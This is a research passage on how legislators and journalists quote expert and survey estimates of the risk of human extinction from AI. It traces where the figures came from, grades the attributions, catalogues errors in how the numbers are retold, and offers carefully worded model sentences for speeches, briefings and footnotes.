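One of the witnesses was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) argued that human-level AI might be closer than people had thought. AI Impacts had published dates for this, but Russell's evidence was that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year felt the same way. He also quoted recent remarks by Hinton and by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

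The hearing contains one complete example of material passing from a witness to a senator. In his written testimony, Russell told how the physicist Lord Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell left the story out of his opening remarks, but Blumenthal read Rutherford's words aloud and said they came from Russell's written testimony.

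Even though Blumenthal quoted the sentence accurately, within hours and with Russell sitting in front of him, he drew a different lesson from it. Russell told the story to warn against assuming that human-level AI is far away, but Blumenthal used it to encourage his colleagues, arguing that people have often achieved what others thought impossible and that Congress can therefore manage to regulate AI. The episode shows that senators take material from written statements, so an investigator has to read them even when nobody mentioned the survey aloud.

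The Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings with outside experts, covered "doomsday scenarios" on December 6, 2023. In his opening statement, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, referred to the open letter that had called for a six-month pause in AI development, but he gave no survey result or probability (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*).

The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 15 outside participants. Three of them disagreed about the danger in their written statements, and none of the three included the AI Impacts figures.

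- Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement and noted that many researchers and industry leaders had signed it.
- Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement*, called human extinction "the most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI before anyone knows how to align it with human aims. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
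- Omaar, in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, compared the alarm with earlier fears that a particle accelerator would destroy the Earth. Hodan Omaar is an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank.

Bourgon had an obvious reason to leave the survey out, because a median of 5 or 10 percent would have made his own position look extreme. Omaar had some reason to mention it, if only to attack it, so her omission suggests she did not see it as a central argument for the other side. The remaining 12 participants may have cited it. The forum met behind closed doors, so the written statements do not show what people said in the room.

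Omaar cited a 2020 survey about existential risk from AI, so anyone relying on keywords could mistake her statement for a use of the figure. The survey asked experts which scenarios they found most plausible, and she used it to argue that researchers no longer agree on what the danger is.

Her statement also defines existential harms as those that would annihilate humanity or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Hill had used nearly the same words in Canberra ten months earlier. The wording goes back to a definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2002, and writers on the subject have repeated it ever since, so the similarity doesn't show that she had read Hill's speech. An investigator should check whether "as bad as human extinction" is just as common.

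Several of these speakers needed to show that experts were worried, and in 2023 they could cite signed statements instead of the survey. Fairfax and Russell used the Center for AI Safety's statement, and Schumer used the letter calling for a pause. Speakers who cite a list of famous signatories don't have to explain medians or response rates, and opponents cannot object that most of the people invited never replied. But the list is less informative, because a signature does not show how likely the signatory thinks extinction is.

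### State bill analyses

State legislatures require a separate search. Two bills particularly worth checking are California's SB 1047, a 2024 proposal for safety rules on the largest AI models, and New York's RAISE Act, a later law on the same subject. California committee staff write an analysis before each hearing on a bill, and New York sponsors attach a memorandum explaining why the law is needed.

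A California bill analysis typically contains several people's words. Legislative staff describe the bill in their own voice, quote the legislator's reasons for introducing it, and summarize letters from supporters and opponents. If the survey figure appears in a summary of a supporter's letter, an investigator can conclude only that a campaign group used it and that staff passed it on to the committee. If staff use the figure in their own explanation of the problem, they have chosen to rely on it, and a footnote will often name the source.

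The wording can show which version of the figure legislators had. The number 738 points to the 2022 edition of the survey, and 2,778 to the 2023 edition. A range of 38 to 51 percent almost certainly comes from the preprint, and "our inability to control AI" suggests the talk by Harris and Raskin. Until someone has read these documents, we can't say whether either bill drew on the survey.

### Grading the attributions

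Three grades are enough for most purposes. An attribution is *declared* if the speaker names the source. It is *probable* if the speaker names no source, but the dates fit and the speech shares a distinctive feature with an earlier text that no other candidate source explains as well. Otherwise, it is *unknown*. Each part of a speech needs its own grade, since a speaker may have taken a comparison from one source and a number from another.

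| Speaker | What he used | Likely source | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strasburger | A 2022 survey with a 10 percent threshold | AI Impacts, 2022 edition | Probable |
| Strasburger | "As bad as human extinction" | Abstract of the 2023 preprint, perhaps through a retelling | Probable |
| Strasburger | The text he worked from | – | Unknown |
| Strasburger | "5% to 20%" | – | Unknown |
| Fairfax | The aeroplane question | Harris and Raskin, probably through others | Probable |
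| Fairfax | The 5 percent | – | Unknown |
| Hill | Most of his argument | Naudé and Barten's article | Declared |
| Blumenthal | Rutherford's remark | Russell's written testimony | Declared |

Some of the attributions graded "probable" are stronger than others. The link between Strasburger and the AI Impacts surveys would be hard to dismiss. The attribution for Fairfax's aeroplane comparison is weaker because it relies on how popular the comparison was that spring, and it would no longer hold if an older version with 5 percent turned up.

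An email to Strasburger's office might settle two of the unknowns. Asking for the briefing or notes themselves would be best, because a staff member asked months later where a number came from may look it up again and unknowingly name the wrong source.

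## Tracing the personal estimates that legislators quote

Strasburger was unusual in citing a survey. The table below lists eight speeches, letters and other prepared texts in which seven legislators cited experts on the danger from AI between January and September 2026. Six give a probability, and in five of those six the probability comes from individuals.

| Date in 2026 | Legislator | Occasion | Who or what the legislator cited | Probability |
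|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 8 | Lord Fairfax | House of Lords debate | Anthropic's chief executive; the 2023 statement on extinction risk | 10 to 25% |
| January 8 | Lord Goldsmith | The same debate | The 2023 statement | None |
| January 29 | Lord Strasburger | House of Lords debate | A survey of AI researchers | At least 10%, according to "a majority" |
| February 25 | Bernie Sanders | US Senate speech | Geoffrey Hinton | None |
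| Around April 30 | Bernie Sanders | Panel on Capitol Hill | Hinton; the 2023 statement | 10 to 20% |
| May | Andrew Leigh | Lecture in Tasmania | Toby Ord | One in six |
| September | Josh Hawley | Letter to OpenAI | "Three Anthropic researchers" | Over 10% |
| September | Ruben Gallego | Press release about a letter | Evan Hubinger | Over 10% |

The sample's five-to-one ratio of names to surveys can't show that legislators now prefer names. Only four of the texts are speeches in a parliament, and two of those give a probability, one from a survey and one from a company executive. Hawley and Gallego were reacting to the same event, so their texts are hardly independent. Names are also easier to search for than surveys. A search for Hinton's name will find speeches that mention him, but will miss many of the ways a legislator can paraphrase a survey.

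The sample also cannot show a change over time. It includes nothing from 2025, and the legislators who cited experts in 2023 mostly relied on named people and signed statements too.

### The original estimates

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on AI, gave his range of 10 to 20 percent on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme that December. He had earlier put the risk at 10 percent, and when the host asked whether his view had changed, he answered, "Not really, 10 to 20," according to *‘Godfather of AI’ Revises His Odds of AI Destroying Humanity* (2024), a news story that a blog reposted on December 27. Hinton replied "If anything" when the host pointed out that this was higher than before.

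His reported answer names no event or deadline. Both come from the earlier estimate that the host was asking about, which news outlets described differently. The reposted story gave it as a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. The Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* gave it as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome for humanity", which people could survive. Most retellings give the new range as the chance of extinction within 30 years. That is probably what Hinton meant, but it is worth listening to the recording if the exact event matters.

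Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given two figures. The older one, 10 to 25 percent, seems to come from a 2023 podcast interview. Those who repeat it disagree about what it measures. *AI Safety Briefing*, an undated advocacy handout for Congress, gives it as the chance of "civilizational catastrophe", while Fairfax told the Lords it was the chance of AI "destroying humanity". Fairfax's version is more extreme, because a catastrophe could wreck civilization and still leave billions of people alive. In 2025 Amodei told Axios that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". That phrase is even vaguer and could cover a permanent dictatorship as well as extinction.

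In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years from all causes, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war. His estimate for AI alone was one in ten. As in Bostrom's definition, existential catastrophe includes disasters that people survive, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilization.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave the newest of these estimates in September 2026.

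| Person | Estimate | Event | Time span | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | One in six | Existential catastrophe from any cause | 100 years | 2020 |
| Amodei | 10 to 25% | Civilizational catastrophe, or the destruction of humanity | None given | Probably 2023 |
| Hinton | 10 to 20% | AI wipes out humanity | 30 years | December 2024 |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 2025 |
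| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | September 2026 |

In a speech these numbers sound much alike, but the time spans make them very different. If the risk were the same in every decade, a probability *p* over *n* decades would correspond to a risk per decade of

1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*)

If the risk is constant over time, Hinton's 10 to 20 percent over three decades comes to between 3.5 and 7.2 percent per decade, and Ord's one in six over ten decades comes to 1.8 percent. Hubinger's estimate is over 10 percent for a single decade, so he is considerably more worried than Hinton, even though his number looks like the bottom of Hinton's range. The assumption of a constant risk is crude, because the danger presumably depends on when superhuman AI arrives. Amodei's figures have no deadline, so they can't be converted.

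### Fairfax and Amodei's range

In July 2023 Fairfax asked the Lords about unnamed engineers and a 5 percent chance of a crash. When he opened a debate on AI risks on January 8, 2026, he cited a more traceable source, the chief executive of Anthropic, who he said had "assessed the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%" (Hansard, *AI Systems*, 2026). He did not say when or where the chief executive gave that estimate.

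Amodei had given Axios the single figure of 25 percent the year before, so Fairfax was quoting an older estimate. He or a helper may have worked from an older document, or preferred the range because it sounds more careful. He thanked ControlAI for supporting him "in preparing this speech". Lord Hunt thanked the same group three weeks later, when he opened the debate on superintelligence and also quoted Amodei. These thanks don't show which parts of the speeches ControlAI supplied, but they make its briefings the obvious place to look for the figure. A 2025 briefing that contained both the range and the words "destroying humanity" would probably be the source.

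### Sanders and Hinton

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, cited many figures in his Senate speech of February 25, 2026 (Congressional Record, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but none for extinction. He said that AI and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade, that 72 percent of teenagers had used AI for companionship, and that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. He also said that many experts, including Hinton, "have told me that there is a real chance" of people losing control to AI.

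Hinton's range had been public for 14 months by then. Sanders may not have known it, or he may have preferred what he had heard in person. Losing control is a different event from extinction, and nobody else can check what was said in a private conversation. Sanders also said in the speech that AI companies were building "this plane" while flying it. Anyone searching for the airplane comparison could mistake this for it, but the phrase is a common figure of speech unrelated to the survey.

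About two months later, Sanders did use the number, at a panel he convened on Capitol Hill with two North American and two Chinese experts. He quoted Hinton as giving a "10 to 20% chance for AI to wipe us out", but left out the 30-year timeframe. The transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* dates the event to "Friday (April 30)", but April 30 was a Thursday. The time difference probably explains the error, since Sanders thanked his Chinese guests for joining at seven in the morning, when it was still the previous evening in Washington.

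Sanders asked the panel whether Hinton was exaggerating. Max Tegmark, whose 2023 article had spread the survey claim, said that the risk was probably "a lot higher than 20%" if AI remained unregulated. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, put it above 50 percent if nobody acted. Krueger added that Hinton's personal view was closer to 50 percent and that Hinton lowered it only because other experts disagreed.

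If Krueger is right, Hinton's range is partly a summary of what other experts think, so a speaker who quotes both Hinton and a survey of AI researchers would be counting some of the same opinions twice. Sanders's audience heard both, because Krueger went on to say that multiple surveys showed "most AI experts" giving at least a 10 percent chance to "human extinction or something equivalently bad". That description of the outcome is more careful than most retellings, but "most" was too strong in April 2026, when the newest published results put the share of respondents giving at least a 10 percent chance at 38 to 51 percent. Krueger made the claim, not Sanders, so it doesn't count as a legislator citing the survey.

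Krueger also told the panel that it would be insane to accept even "a 10% chance of extinction in the next 10 years." He was describing a hypothetical person's view, four months before Hubinger stated nearly the same view as his own. A legislator who mentioned 10 percent and ten years that summer therefore can't have taken the figures from Hubinger, and matching figures alone don't show that a later mention came from him.

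When Sanders invited Hinton to brief senators on September 16, Common Dreams restored the deadline that Sanders had dropped, giving the estimate as a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction "within three decades". The reporter had evidently used an earlier account instead of the senator's version.

### Leigh and Ord

Andrew Leigh, Australia's assistant minister for productivity and a former economist, gave a lecture on the economics of extinction to the Tasmanian Economic Society in May 2026. De Silva previewed it for the news agency AAP in *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans*. Leigh defined extinction as "the complete loss of our species". He then said that Ord put the odds of "such a catastrophe" at one in six over the coming century.

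Ord's estimate also includes disasters with survivors, so Leigh described a narrower event than Ord did. Leigh attributed only part of the risk to AI, naming engineered pandemics as the other most likely cause. But the preview's headline and opening sentence are about AI, and one in six is the only probability it gives. Many readers will have concluded that Ord gives AI a one-in-six chance of killing everyone, which is well above his figure for AI. The preview reports what Leigh planned to say, so the lecture itself may have been clearer.

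### The statement without a number

Fairfax, Goldsmith and Sanders all quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The *AI Safety Briefing* counts at least 695 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No single expert's estimate appears in more than two of the eight texts.

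All three legislators quoted the sentence accurately, although Fairfax left out the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. He then said that in his opinion preventing extinction should be "the" global priority, and made clear that he was going further than the signatories. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent could readily sign the original sentence but might well be unwilling to sign Fairfax's version.

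Goldsmith made a small mistake that could help identify his source. According to Hansard, he told the Lords in January 2026 that hundreds of experts had "recently" signed the letter, which was more than two and a half years old. A speechwriter who copied from an article or briefing written in 2023 would make the same mistake, so a search for his source should start with texts from that summer, though he may just have been speaking loosely.

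Sanders's panel shows how closely such evidence can be connected. He quoted the Center's statement and the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, then introduced Krueger as the initiator of the statement and Tegmark as the organizer of the letter. Because Sanders stated these roles, an attentive listener could see the overlap, but others in the audience could easily have taken the two documents and the two experts as four separate warnings.

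### From Coxon's resignation to Gallego's press release

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and explained why in an X thread, which The Tribune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes at length. He wrote, without giving a probability, that "the people building AI" believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes the reply in full. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger wrote, and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He switched from "we" to "I" when he gave the number. He also moved the deadline from the end of the decade, which was three or four years away, to ten years from the post, in 2036.

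Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, also gave no percentage when he wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years.

| Text | Event | Probability | Deadline | Whose view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's post | AI "could kill us all" | None | End of the decade | "The people building AI" |
| Hubinger's reply | AI kills all humans | Over 10% | Next decade | His own |
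| Marks's post | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | None | "Next few years" | AI developers |
| Hawley's letter | AI "could kill all human beings" | Over 10% | Next decade | Three Anthropic researchers |
| Gallego's press release | AI "destroys humanity" | Over 10% | Next decade | Hubinger |

The press began to conflate the posts within a day. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened with "three Anthropic researchers" warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which was Coxon's deadline, not Hubinger's. Briefly's *Shut It Down* (2026) described Hubinger as a former Anthropic researcher, apparently confusing him with Coxon. Fortune (2026) distinguished between the two men and reported Hubinger's estimate correctly, but called him Anthropic's head of alignment.

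Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wrote to OpenAI the same week about a cyberattack by its AI agents. In the letter, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported, he said that "three Anthropic researchers expressed publicly" a greater than 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade. He had the event, the threshold and the deadline right, but Hubinger's is the only one of these posts that gives a number, so the letter makes his estimate sound as if all three researchers shared it.

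The count of three may have come from the story Axios published the day before it reported on the letter. Anyone reading the posts could also have counted Coxon, Hubinger and Marks, so the shared count is only moderate evidence of this. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* quoted the letter's sentence without correcting the mistake, while Kapko, writing for the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, credited the estimate to Hubinger alone.

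Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the Senate's two party leaders that month asking for a select committee on AI, with equal standing for both parties and subpoena power. His office's press release, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, correctly attributes the estimate to Hubinger, but says he wrote that "there is a more than ten-percent chance" of AI destroying humanity within ten years. Replacing Hubinger's "I personally think" with "there is" makes the estimate read like a finding.

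The release adds that Anthropic had "no plan in place at the company to tackle the problem". Hubinger had written that Anthropic was "trying its best", and then that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to ensure that AI far smarter than people pursues the goals its developers intend. The release leaves out both the praise and the technical problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, and other reporters had already shortened the passage to Anthropic having "no plan yet", so the wording can't be used to identify which article Gallego's staff had read. The release cites the Wall Street Journal for Coxon's resignation but gives no source for Hubinger's post.

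Hubinger had also written that the risk from existing models was low. GDN Online included this in its report, along with his worry that AI might soon start to improve itself. Gallego's staff left out the remark about existing models, and so did Hawley in his sentence about the three researchers. A reader of either could not tell that Hubinger was talking about systems that don't exist yet.

The estimate appears in the press release's introduction, which is in the staff's words, but not in the passages quoted from the letter. In one of those passages, Gallego plays down the importance of such numbers, writing that Congress "does not need to resolve every disagreement among experts about timelines or probabilities" before it acts. It would therefore be wrong to say that the letter relied on the 10 percent figure without first finding it there. The wording can't show whether the figure influenced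 his request.

### What a name adds and what it leaves out

The main advantage of naming a person is that readers can trace the claim quickly, if the person said the words in public. Anyone can compare Gallego's sentence with Hubinger's post and see within a minute what changed. Strasburger's sentence about an unnamed survey takes far longer to trace, and its immediate source is still unknown. Sanders's February speech also names a person, Hinton, but the claim can be traced only to a private conversation.

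Names also carry authority, especially those of people inside the companies. Researchers, including Stuart Russell, had testified to the Senate in 2023. Yet Sam Silverman, a technology policy adviser, said in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* that this resignation was the first time most politicians had "actually heard from a researcher". A resignation is easier to understand than testimony, and far more people saw this one than saw the Senate hearings.

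Critics of a personal estimate can attack the person who gave it, which they can't do with a survey. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon told Axios he had left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares vested, which makes it hard to argue that he was promoting the company for money. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* adds that he decided on his own to leave and then sought advice from people in the AI safety community, who quickly spread his posts. His critics see a coordinated campaign for regulation. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of what Coxon and Hubinger wrote could be "PR and marketing", as both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Once a legislator cites one person as the evidence, much of the argument is about that person's motives, which have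 no bearing on whether 10 percent is a good estimate.

Hubinger did not explain how AI might kill everyone, so Newport, also a computer scientist, had to guess. He thought Hubinger was probably referring to AI agents that run for days with hacking tools and no supervision, and he argued that companies could simply stop building those. Hubinger may have had something quite different in mind. A Senate committee could ask him what he meant, which it can't do with anonymous survey respondents.

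The drawback of quoting a personal estimate is that the legislator picks the expert, usually because of the expert's answer. A survey team chooses whom to ask before it knows what they will answer. Respondents to the 2024 AI Impacts survey disagreed so widely that a senator could find a qualified researcher to support almost any number. From an accurate quotation of Hinton, an audience learns what he thinks but not how many of his colleagues agree.

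Coxon and Marks tried to supply that missing information themselves. Coxon wrote that the people building AI shared his fear, and Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both are claims about a whole group, which a survey could test, but neither man offered figures. They may well be right. The AI Impacts team thinks its survey reaches too few people at the leading companies, so its results can't show whether the two men are right. An anonymous poll of the companies' research staff could show this if it used one of the existing survey questions and the companies published the answers.

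## Sorting the errors and stating the figure correctly

In the spring of 2023, the popular claim was that half of researchers saw a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. After AI Impacts released its next results on January 4, 2024, the press settled on 5 percent. That figure appeared in headlines in IFLScience, the Washington Examiner and Gizmodo, which ran *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. Campaigners' earlier mistakes had made the risk look larger, but several of the mistakes made that January made it look smaller.

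A mistake is worth recording if correcting it would change an audience's idea of the risk. The investigator then notes whether the mistake makes the risk look larger or smaller and, where the results allow, by how much.

### Errors about who answered and what they judged

Many retellings attribute the respondents' answers to the whole profession. Portfolio wrote in an article's one-line summary that half of AI researchers gave a probability of at least 10 percent, although it warned in the article that the sample does not represent the AI industry. Nobody can say whether this error raises or lowers the apparent risk, because that depends on the views of the nine in ten invitees who never replied. Gizmodo called the respondents "the leading AI scientists", which leaves the percentage unchanged but gives it more authority.

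Another error is to treat the result from one wording of the question as if it applied to all of them. Gizmodo opened with a 5 percent chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but that was the median for the general wording. The median for the control wording, which matches Gizmodo's description, was 10 percent. Harari, Harris and Raskin had made the opposite mistake in their New York Times essay, presenting a result from the control wording as one about AI in general. Grace and colleagues guard against both mistakes in the journal version of their paper by beginning the sentence that gives the range of results with "Depending on how we asked".

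Leaving out disempowerment raises the apparent risk of extinction. Nobody can work out by how much, since no edition asked about extinction separately. The Washington Examiner wrote of an "extinction-level event", and the researchers probably deserve some of the blame. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues call the whole category "extinction-level outcomes" and put the results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", which a reporter in a hurry will take literally.

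The Washington Examiner also replaced HLMI with "superintelligence". It then reported 2047 as the year by which AI has an even chance of outperforming people on the survey's 39 tasks, but 2047 is the forecast for HLMI, which covers every task. Respondents expected AI to be able to do most of the 39 within ten years. Both mistakes change the kind of AI readers imagine but not the probability, so their effect on the apparent risk is unclear.

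Leaving out the condition that HLMI will exist overstates the risk, usually only a little. If a respondent is 90 percent sure that HLMI will exist, an answer of 10 percent implies an overall risk of 9 percent. Grace and colleagues left out the condition in their preprint's abstract, which gives a range of 37.8 to 51.4 percent for "advanced AI". The 37.8 comes from a question that respondents answered on the assumption that HLMI will exist. The news site DailyAI repeated the range without the condition.

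Some writers add a deadline. In a set of short opinions for The Conversation by Snoswell, Niusha Shafiabady and several other Australian academics, Shafiabady gave the median probability of extinction-level outcomes "in this century" as about 5 percent. The 2023 survey question about the next hundred years did have a median of 5 percent, but that period runs to 2123. If the risk were the same every year, 5 percent by 2123 would be 3.9 percent by 2100.

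The same mistake distorts short forecasts more. The Los Angeles Times reported Evan Hubinger's ten-year estimate correctly in its article of September 2026, but the bullet points above the article present one man's estimate as that of "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and move the deadline to "this decade". If the risk is constant, 10 percent over ten years implies a little over 4 percent by the end of 2030, so the bullet points more than double his estimate for that period.

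### Errors in the number itself

IFLScience reported 5 percent as the mean answer to both the general and the hundred-year wordings of the question, but 5 percent was the median. The means were 16.2 percent for the general wording and 14.4 percent for the hundred-year one, about three times as high.

The news site Decrypt mistook the median probability for a share of respondents, reporting that only around 5 percent of them felt there was a high chance of extinction. The true share depends on what counts as high. In the 2023 edition, 10 percent of respondents, double Decrypt's figure, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25 percent chance. Between 38 and 51 percent, or eight to ten times Decrypt's figure, gave at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the question.

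This mistake is easy to make because other surveys do report small shares of people. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in a free-response question. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on the Romanian technology site Playtech, describes a survey of 103 researchers, run by the publication Cybernews in October 2026, in which 9.7 percent expected AI to have an extremely negative impact on humanity. That figure is a share of respondents, whereas the very similar 10 percent in AI Impacts' latest edition is a median probability.

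Some reports also misstate the thresholds. AI Impacts gives the correct threshold in its summary of the 2023 results, but its post on X the same month, which DailyAI reproduced, says that a third to a half of participants gave "over 10%". The same mistake appears in the preprint, and it makes the risk look higher. Gizmodo made a threshold lower, reporting that roughly half of the optimists in 2023 gave an extremely bad outcome a "non-zero" chance, which would include an answer of 0.01 percent, when nearly half had given it at least a 5 percent chance.

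A correctly quoted figure can still mislead if it comes from an old edition of a survey and readers take it as current. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares 241 AI language models' answers to the general wording with those of the 1,321 researchers who answered it in 2023. The researchers' median then was 5 percent, half the models' figure. In the 2024 edition, the median on the same question was 10 percent, which matches the models' figure. The older data may have been a sensible choice, since the models probably learned from published surveys and the comparison needs individual answers. But a reader who wants to know what researchers think now will come away with half the newest figure.

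An outdated figure can also be too high. The *If Anyone Builds It* website, for example, used the 48 percent from 2022 after the result for that question had fallen to 38 percent.

### The retellings side by side

The table leaves out verbatim copies. It includes retellings of Hubinger's personal estimate, because legislators use it in the same way as the survey.

| Retelling | Raises the apparent risk | Lowers it | Effect unclear |
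|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and Raskin, March 2023 | Leaves out disempowerment | – | Turns respondents into AI researchers |
| Klein, March 2023 | Leaves out disempowerment in his follow-up question | – | – |
| Harari and colleagues, March 2023 | Gives a control result as a general one | – | Turns respondents into "top academics" |
| NBC Nightly News, spring 2023 | Leaves out the HLMI condition | – | Turns respondents into AI researchers |
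| Tegmark, April 2023 | Leaves out disempowerment; gives a control result as a general one | – | Turns respondents into "all AI researchers" |
| Washington Examiner, January 2024 | Leaves out disempowerment | – | Turns HLMI into superintelligence |
| IFLScience, January 2024 | Repeats "greater than 10 percent" from the preprint | Calls the median a mean | – |
| Gizmodo, January 2024 | Leaves out disempowerment | Gives the general median for loss of control; turns "at least 5%" into "non-zero" | Turns respondents into "leading" scientists |
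| Decrypt, January 2024 | Leaves out disempowerment | Turns the median into a share of people | – |
| DailyAI, January 2024 | Leaves out the HLMI condition; repeats "over 10%" | – | – |
| Scientific American, 2024 | – | – | – |
| Pillay, September 2024 | – | – | – |
| Shafiabady, undated | Shortens 100 years to "this century" | – | – |
| Strasburger, January 2026 | Gives a 2022 result as "a majority" | – | Turns HLMI into superintelligence |
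| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, March 2026 | – | – | – |
| Krueger, April 2026 | Turns "about half" into "most" | – | Turns respondents into AI experts |
| Hawley, September 2026 | Credits one researcher's estimate to three | – | – |
| Gallego, September 2026 | States a personal view as a fact | – | – |
| Los Angeles Times, summary, September 2026 | Credits one researcher's estimate to several; shortens the deadline | – | – |
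| Portfolio, summary, October 2026 | – | – | Turns respondents into AI researchers |
| *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026 | – | Uses the older edition | – |

### Whether the errors mostly inflate the risk

Sixteen of the 21 retellings contain an error that raises the apparent risk, and four contain one that lowers it.

Among the survey retellings, the largest measurable errors all understate the risk. IFLScience cut the average to a third, Gizmodo halved the median for loss of control, and Decrypt reported at most an eighth of the number of people who gave 10 percent or more. The measurable errors that overstate the risk are mostly small, such as 10 percent instead of 9 or 5 percent instead of 3.9. The most common overstatement comes from leaving out disempowerment, and its size is unknown. The omission hardly matters if nearly all respondents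 had extinction in mind, but it is the most serious error in the table if most were thinking of a permanent loss of power with billions of survivors.

A hand-picked sample can't support much more than this. A search for "half of AI researchers" will find people who chose the most alarming version of the result, while people who think the danger is small seldom quote the survey, so they have fewer chances to get it wrong. The rows also aren't independent, because Harris or Raskin had a part in three of the first five, and Hawley, Gallego and the Los Angeles Times all started from one post by Hubinger.

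The sample casts doubt on the idea that people always inflate the figure deliberately. The three outlets that lowered it in January 2024 had nothing obvious to gain, and at least two of them misunderstood what a median is. Campaigners can also misread statistics innocently, but a mistake that helps their cause is less likely to seem odd to them, so they are less likely to check the source.

A better test would use a news database to collect every article about the 2023 results published in January 2024, including the accurate ones. Two people would mark the errors separately, without knowing the study's hypothesis. With 100 articles, a share near half would have a margin of error of about 10 points, which is enough to distinguish a strong tendency to inflate from an even split. This result would apply only to the press, and speeches would need their own sample.

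### Model sentences

The newest results are from the 2024 edition. The numbers below come from Portfolio, and SMARTmania gives the same median and number of answers. An office that plans to use them should still check them against AI Impacts' own results, to keep a newspaper's error out of the official record.

For a speech:

> About half the AI researchers who answered a survey in December 2024 saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity or leave it permanently powerless.

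The result was 51 percent, so "about half" is right and "most" would overstate it. "Permanently powerless" replaces the survey's phrase about disempowerment, which is hard to say aloud. These questions have no HLMI condition, so none needs to be restored. A speaker with time for a second sentence could add that about a quarter of respondents (26 percent) put the chance at 25 percent or more.

For a briefing:

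> In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. It asked, in three versions, how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Of the 1,489 people who answered, 51 percent put the chance at 10 percent or more, and the median answer was 10 percent. On the broadest version, the median had been 5 percent in 2023. About one in ten of those invited replied, and being an expert in AI research does not make someone an expert in forecasting. Respondents disagreed about slowing AI down, with 34 percent preferring slower progress, 34 percent faster and 29 percent the current pace.

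The last three sentences matter more to someone deciding how to vote than to a listener in the gallery. The 2023 median shows that the typical answer can double between two editions of the survey, and the replies on pace keep readers from treating worry about extinction as support for a particular bill. A member who wants evidence of support for a policy can cite the 72 percent who wanted more research on AI safety.

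For a footnote:

AI Impacts fielded its 2024 Expert Survey on Progress in AI in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations and had a 10% response rate. Respondents gave a probability for AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Across three wordings of the question combined, the 1,489 responses had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.2%, and 51% were 10% or more.

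The number of answers has to match the result beside it. The general wording alone had a mean of 18.3 percent, but 1,489 is the count for all three wordings together, so a footnote with "18.3%, n = 1,489" would combine two different results. SMARTmania describes the 1,489 as answers to a single question, which might lead to this mistake. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* sets a good example by printing the question in full, giving both the median and the mean, and separating the 1,321 people who answered the question from the 2,778 who took the survey.

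The footnote should also name AI Impacts, because "a recent survey of AI researchers" could now mean the Cybernews survey. In a speech, the date is usually enough to tell the two surveys apart.

All of these sentences will go out of date when the next edition appears. A speaker who wants a line that will probably last longer can use Katja Grace's statement in the AI Impacts FAQ that the median view puts at least a 5 percent chance on "extinction or similar". It is less striking than the popular claim but much harder to get wrong, and it fits the medians for 2022, 2023 and 2024.

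Whatever else a speaker cuts for time, these parts have to stay:
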